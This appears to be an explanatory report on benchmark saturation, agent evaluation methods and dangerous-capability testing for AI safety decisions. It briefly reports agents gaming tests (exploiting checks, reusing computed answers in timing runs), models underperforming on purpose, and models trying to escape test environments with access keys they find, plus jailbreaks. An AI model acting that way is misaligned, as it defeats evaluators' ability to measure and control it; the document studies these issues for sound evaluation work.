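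Adopting the second requirement amounts to choosing a logarithm, although they describe the logarithm as derived. The requirement makes a cut from 60 seconds to 30 count as much as a cut from 30 to 15, even though the first saves twice as many seconds. This suits code that people will run on ever larger inputs, but someone who waits for the same report every morning may care more about the seconds saved. The formula also needs a quantity with a natural zero, which many data-science metrics lack, so for those they recommend a linear score with the same floor and limit.

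Evaluators can compare versions of a benchmark when scores use fixed reference points rather than a moving pass mark. In a trial that split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, rerunning three agents was enough to put both halves on one scale, with an accuracy within 1 to 3 points of that from rerunning every old model. Running times depend on the hardware, so evaluators have to time the baseline and the reference solution again on the machine that runs the agents.

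### How many tasks have something to grade

A graded score needs a quantity to measure, and most agentic tasks don't have one. Dong, Zhan and Hu read the tests for all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 18 tasks whose tests compute a quantity and compare it with a threshold. In one of these, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the query, checks whether it is fast enough and discards the time. They found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. Samples that small can't rule out a true share of 10% to 15%, but some tasks, such as changing a flight booking, clearly have only a right or wrong result and no quantity to grade.

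They then reran 13 of the 18 tasks with four models, three times each, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scoring. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, every run by these three models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9x for Claude and 1.3x for the other two, about the same as the reference solution. Across all tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution.

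These differences are large, but they hardly changed the ranking. Graded scoring separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail scoring, and the extra pair was no longer separated when only passing runs were compared. The agents also didn't know that exceeding the requirement by a wider margin would count. A model that stops once it has met the stated requirement may be able to do much better, so in a fair test of ability, agents would have to be told to aim for the best possible result.

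A graded score also gives agents more to gain from cheating. Two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed by exploiting the test, but their unusual values made them easy to spot. Ma and colleagues had to reject programs that computed an answer once and reused it in later timing runs.

Partial credit can reward unfinished work that is of no use, since half of a security fix may be worth nothing. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 senior-level programming tasks, computes a graded score but ranks models by pass rate. An attempt passes only if it meets every critical requirement, and a partly met requirement counts as unmet. This rule makes sense where a user would reject incomplete work, even if it distinguishes less finely between models.

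### Cost as a separate measure

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in cost. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that six of the tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0 record their token use, and that the median number of tokens per run varied among them by a factor of 7.3. For the four with known prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The agent with the lowest cost per run used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices alone are a poor guide to what a run will cost.

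*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a result from a published paper using that paper's code. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort both solved 38 of them, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

Including cost in the main score would require deciding how much quality a dollar is worth, and the ranking depends heavily on that choice. When Dong, Zhan and Hu combined quality and cost on ALE-Bench and varied the exchange rate between them from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighboring pairs changed order. Such a composite also ranked the later models in somewhat the opposite order from human contest standards, because it mostly rewarded low cost.

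Kapoor and colleagues instead report cost beside accuracy and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that have the best accuracy for what they cost. Each step along the frontier leads to a more expensive agent with a higher score, but the gains in score have the same statistical problem as the gaps between neighboring ranks. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, analyzed seven of the benchmarks on that leaderboard and found that 27 of the 35 gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The reported costs also need checking, since they differed from estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7.

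### What the transcript adds

Pass/fail scoring also ignores the transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what this hides. A coding agent may have worked out a fix or copied it from the project's history. One failed run may have made a small syntax error, while another may have deleted a whole branch of code. The paper also cites a study by Whitfill and colleagues in which project maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests.

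Some of these problems appear only once agents are good. Nadgir and colleagues studied transcripts from CORE-Bench Hard, an earlier version with 45 tasks, after scores had approached the maximum. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed a shortcut, such as reading the result from a file left in the project. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter either. On the corrected tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses but had different weaknesses in each, with different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks.

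*AgentLens* (2026) rated how 1,136 passing coding runs reached their result. It classed 20.2% as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as lucky, meaning a weak process happened to produce a passing patch. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs the patch, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the agent will do on the next, harder task.

### Predicting ability from solved tasks

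If stronger models solve easy tasks in a recognizably different way, transcripts could rank models that all score 100%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests this idea on past models across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

1. The researchers sorted models by the half-year of their release. To predict the abilities of one half-year's models (the targets), they used seven or eight models from the half-year before (the references).
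2. They called a task saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They measured every model's true ability on the remaining, harder tasks with item response theory.
3. They selected up to 100 saturated tasks in each field and kept only the transcripts of correct solutions, so whether a model had succeeded gave nothing away.
4. A language model, itself one of the three strongest references, saw two correct solutions to the same task and had to say which came from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders.
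5. Comparisons between references, whose abilities were known, showed how strongly the judge's preferences tracked real differences. The researchers used this relationship to place each target on the ability scale.

The last step calculates the gap in ability between two models by dividing the log-odds that the judge prefers one to the other by k, the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge prefers a new model to a reference in 30 of 40 comparisons. The method adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the log-odds are log(31/11) = 1.04. If k is 0.8, the new model is about 1.3 units more able than the reference. The final prediction is a weighted average over references and benchmarks, pulled slightly toward the references' mean.

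For 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error fell from 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores to 0.26, a reported 5.3-fold reduction. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. When the judge rated one transcript at a time from 1 to 10, the mean squared error was 1.01. Simple features such as length and the number of tool calls gave 0.86, also well above 0.26, so the judge was responding to more than long answers.

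The baseline is very weak, however. All the saturated scores are perfect by design, so the baseline gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which is almost bound to be too low when models are improving quickly. In the study's own estimates of overall coding ability, the average rose from −0.91 in early 2025 to 0.31 in late 2025 and 1.33 in early 2026. By a rough calculation, the second rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the error the baseline would make on the early-2026 models.

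A slightly better rule would add the previous half-year's gain to the latest average, which predicts 1.52 for every coding model in early 2026. On those estimates, this rule cuts the baseline's squared error by a factor of eight without using transcripts. Pairwise judging cut it by a factor of about 15 in the same field and period, though on the slightly different scale of the harder tasks. The transcripts therefore seem to contain information beyond the general trend, but much less than the comparison with the baseline suggests. The trend rule isn't reliable either, because in mathematics, where progress slowed, it would have overshot and done worse than the baseline. Pairwise judging also did worse than the baseline in mathematics, with an error of 0.57 against 0.41.

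The error also depends on how saturation is defined. Target models could still fail some of the "saturated" tasks, and the researchers left those transcripts out. When they kept only tasks that every reference and target model had solved, the error was about half the baseline's instead of a fifth. In coding it was still about a fifth, but in science the method no longer beat the baseline, probably because short answers to science questions leave less room for visible differences than long agentic transcripts do.

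The judges failed most clearly on the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In early 2025, judges from late 2024 predicted the mathematical ability of three ordinary new models well, with an error of 0.24. For five reasoning models the error was 6.20, because the predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37. The judges had learned what differences in ability looked like among older models, and the reasoning models solved problems differently.

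A judge can assess answers superficially. In one published example, two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the stronger model's answer, whichever came first, because it derived the result step by step. The judge didn't notice that the derivation contained a false statement. A developer could presumably train a model to write in the style that judges reward, which would raise its predicted ability without necessarily improving its real ability.

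Pairwise judging is affordable, at $55 to $105 per half-year of models. Its main limitation is that it needs up-to-date reference models. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from the half-year before, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. The references' abilities have to be estimated from tasks that are still hard for them. The method can therefore extend the useful life of a saturated benchmark by perhaps another half-year, but someone still has to write the harder tasks that calibrate it.

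## Whether tests can stay hard enough for safety decisions

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could do serious harm, for example by carrying out a major cyberattack. If it fails the test, they may decide that ordinary safeguards are enough. The reasoning has two premises:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would pass the test.
2. This model fails the test.

If any model with a dangerous capability would pass a test, a model that fails the test lacks that capability. Once the test is saturated, models pass it and can't be cleared this way. A pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since the test may be much easier than the real task. A model that breaks into a small practice program may still be unable to break into a bank whose staff are watching the network.

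The first premise depends on *elicitation*, which means getting the model's best performance. A capable model can fail because its harness is poor, it gets too few attempts, it refuses the request, or it underperforms on purpose. To avoid refusals, developers often test a *helpful-only* version, which doesn't turn down harmful requests.

To see how much each premise matters, suppose evaluators start with a 20% belief that a model is dangerous.

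- With a good test, a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a harmless one never does. A failure lowers the 20% to 2.4%.
- With a weak harness, a dangerous model passes only 40% of the time. A failure then lowers the 20% only to 13%.
- With a saturated test, dangerous and harmless models both pass 90% of the time. A pass leaves the belief at 20%, so the evaluators have learned nothing.

Even a score of zero can be misleading if an attacker can try many times. A model that succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts has a 13% chance of failing all 40 tasks in a test. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts with that model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

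### The case that tests are running out

METR's time-horizon suite can no longer establish an upper limit on the best models' abilities, and developers have had similar trouble with their own tests. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher risk level for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

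Anthropic later tested a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns autonomously. The model scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic noted that the evaluation appears saturated and measures performance in a simulation. The score therefore can't show that the model is below the threshold, and it is only weak evidence that the model is above it.

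Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, the level above High in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra meets the Critical threshold and described stronger protections against misuse.

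*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in an older cybersecurity suite at least once. A newer suite, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra failed most of its Medium and Hard challenges and all of its Elite ones, so the suite is far from saturated. Yet during those tests Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A few successes on real systems can establish a danger even when the overall score is low. A developer who looked only at the share of challenges solved could have drawn a reassuring conclusion about a model that OpenAI places at the Critical level.

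In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells simulated attacks by AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in calling free tests "useless". Slater also thinks that current tests are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. If he is right, passing them is little evidence that a model is dangerous, and failing them would have been reassuring only because they are easy.

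Harder tests could restore the second premise, but they take time and money to build. Timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models may also learn to do the tasks before the benchmark is finished.

### The price of expert judgment

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the underlying shortage is of people who can write and check hard enough tasks. Their model treats a benchmark score as

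s = q + ξ + ε/B

In this formula, q is the AI system's true quality, ξ is a systematic error such as the effect of training exposure, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. "Validity" here means how well the benchmark's tasks separate the best models, which is narrower than whether the tasks are sound. If B halves, the noise in the score doubles and its variance quadruples.

As in item response theory, the tasks closest to the best models' ability contribute most to B, so the most useful tasks get harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a task rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They also expect too little private investment in benchmarks, because the maker of a good benchmark pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with regulators, customers and rival companies.

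The evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

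Harder work does cost more, but this is weak evidence that its cost will rise ever faster, because the data compare tasks with one another and don't track the cost of a useful benchmark task as models improve. Companies that spend tens of thousands of dollars on a single test run can also afford a premium of that size. The scarcity could still become severe if only a handful of people in a field can write a suitable task, since higher pay can't quickly produce more of them.

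The argument about underinvestment doesn't depend on these figures. Based on that argument, Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding. They also recommend keeping benchmarks' live tasks secret while making their methods, governance and saturation status public.

### The reply that harder tests are still possible

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer there, express less worry in a podcast discussion at Epoch AI. Burnham argues that if people want an AI system to do some task and it still can't after half a day of serious effort, someone can build a benchmark from that task. He gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, which lasted about two years even though models that reason at length before answering arrived during that time.

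They accept that costs are rising but expect good tests to become more valuable too. Adamczewski says that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable. He guesses that AI already lets him build benchmarks twice as fast. Burnham suggests releasing a few hard trial tasks first, so that a team finds out early whether models can already do them.

Some designs also need less expert judgment per task. In Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must rebuild an existing command-line program using its documentation and a working copy that it can run, but not the source code. The original program provides the correct outputs, so nobody has to solve the task again to grade it. Authors can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, from ten lines of code to tens of millions, so a harder task doesn't always need a more expert author.

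But MirrorCode also illustrates the pessimists' point. Models solved many of its early tasks before its release. One task was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. At the time of the discussion, the best models couldn't finish the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines, but his best guess was that they could with a larger token budget.

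Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, so experts can set problems they can't solve themselves. Burnham says the bottleneck is finding suitable problems, which AI systems don't do well. That partly supports Esposito and Zhang, because experts' judgment is still the scarce input.

Burnham also considers a benchmark saturated on the day of its release useful, because people learn that AI can do those tasks. That helps anyone tracking progress, but not a developer who needs evidence that a model *can't* do something.

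### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to build a lasting benchmark in *Agents' Last Exam*. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields and include laying out a circuit board, valuing stock options and analyzing brain scans. Scripts usually compare the agent's files with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a basic requirement, such as a machining path that avoids collisions, and an agent that fails it scores zero on the task. The team released only 150 of the tasks and plans to rotate private ones into the public set.

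In June 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks, though it had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. No agent solved more than one of the 38 hardest tasks.

Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard for the first version, lists Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 38.2%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses a revised set of 122 tasks, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. Comparing 24.0% with 45.9% would overstate the progress, because the revised set seems easier. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% on it, up from 38.2% on the first version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6%, up from 34.2%.

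The benchmark can still register improvement in agents, though perhaps less than the pass rate suggests. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit is 77.4%. If every pass counts as 100%, it averaged 58% on the tasks it didn't pass, so many of those runs completed much of the task. The top four agents are within 3.3 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so their ranking already means little.

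A low score on this benchmark would be poor evidence of safety in any case. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because it lacked specialist knowledge. Agents also tended to write scripts when the task called for graphical software. An agent with these weaknesses might fail at architectural modeling but still be good at attacking computers, because much of that work is writing code and running commands.

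### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness gap

ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for a much shorter time. By November 2026, the year of its release, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from three developers at or near the maximum score: GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The page doesn't name the harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the result with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, and models came close to the maximum score on this one in less time than that.

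Scores from the official harness understated what models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, a method called *compaction*. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

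ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that aren't public. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
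| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the harness accounts for 36 points. Astra did better with OpenAI's memory features and no extended reasoning than at maximum effort without those features. It was also cheaper to run with them at every effort setting.

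The model itself also improved a great deal. With the standard harness, the top OpenAI score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for Astra in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% reflects changes in both the model and the harness.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different developers, which is reasonable for a ranking. But the standard score would be a bad basis for a safety claim. Anyone using OpenAI's API can turn on the two settings, so a dangerous model could fail in the standard harness and succeed for an ordinary customer. Safety evaluators should use the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly have.

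An attacker may use a harness built for a single target. The Decoder reports an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize wants to exclude this kind of help because the strategy came from people and didn't transfer. But an attacker targeting one power station doesn't need a harness that works anywhere else.

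Burnham and Adamczewski are probably right that people can keep writing tests that the best models fail, at least for now. But the pessimists have the better argument about safety decisions, which need a test that is hard, resembles the real danger, and is ready when the developer decides whether to release a model. *Agents' Last Exam* is hard but doesn't meet the other two conditions well. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet them well either, and it is no longer hard enough.

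### What developers use instead

When a benchmark doesn't give a clear answer, developers turn to other kinds of evidence. The costs and delays in the table are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the size of the exercise.

| Method | What it can rule out | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of human uplift | A large benefit to people like the participants, on the tasks tested | High | Months |
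| Expert judgment | Abilities that experienced users would have noticed | Low | Days |
| Long private exercise | Success with the tools, time and budget provided | High | Long to prepare, shorter to repeat |
| Comparison with an assessed model | Greater risk than the earlier model posed | Low | Short |

*Uplift trials* compare people who have AI help with people who don't. They measure whether a model would make a malicious person more successful, which is often what a safety team wants to know. They also avoid the need to work out what a benchmark score means in practice. But the result applies only to the models the participants used, and developers may have released better ones by the time a trial ends.

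A trial can also find no significant effect when the real effect is large. Suppose 75 people work with AI and 75 without, and 10% of those without it succeed. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 28%. If AI doubled the rate to 20%, the trial would miss the effect more than half the time. A trial with novices also wouldn't show what the model could do for an expert, or on its own.

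*Expert judgment* is quick enough for a release decision and can account for things no test measures. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 drew on people who used the model in their own research. But all 16 worked for the company that wanted to release it, and outsiders couldn't check their reasons. They also ruled out only *full* automation of a junior researcher's job, and a model could fall short of that and still speed up research a lot. Outside auditors with access to internal information would be more independent, though the public would still have to trust their judgment.

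Long private exercises are the tests that most closely resemble the real danger. In FrontierCyber, a success is easy to interpret because the model has broken a real system. A failure is less clear, since a determined attacker might spend more than the evaluators did. Realism also brings risks. Slater told Axios that models try to escape from test environments using access keys they find there, which makes it harder to test them in isolation. Governments can use secret information to make such exercises more realistic, and US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models' capabilities.

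*Comparison* needs the least new testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to assess a model behind the frontier, but it can't establish that the most capable model is safe. Any mistake in the first assessment also carries over to the second. A model that is weaker overall might still be stronger in a dangerous field, so developers have to check such fields separately.

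If none of these methods can rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can assume that the model has it and rely on safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The safety argument then needs tests showing that attackers can't get past the safeguards, instead of tests showing that the model would fail at dangerous tasks. According to Axios, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark would measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, as well as whether one exists.
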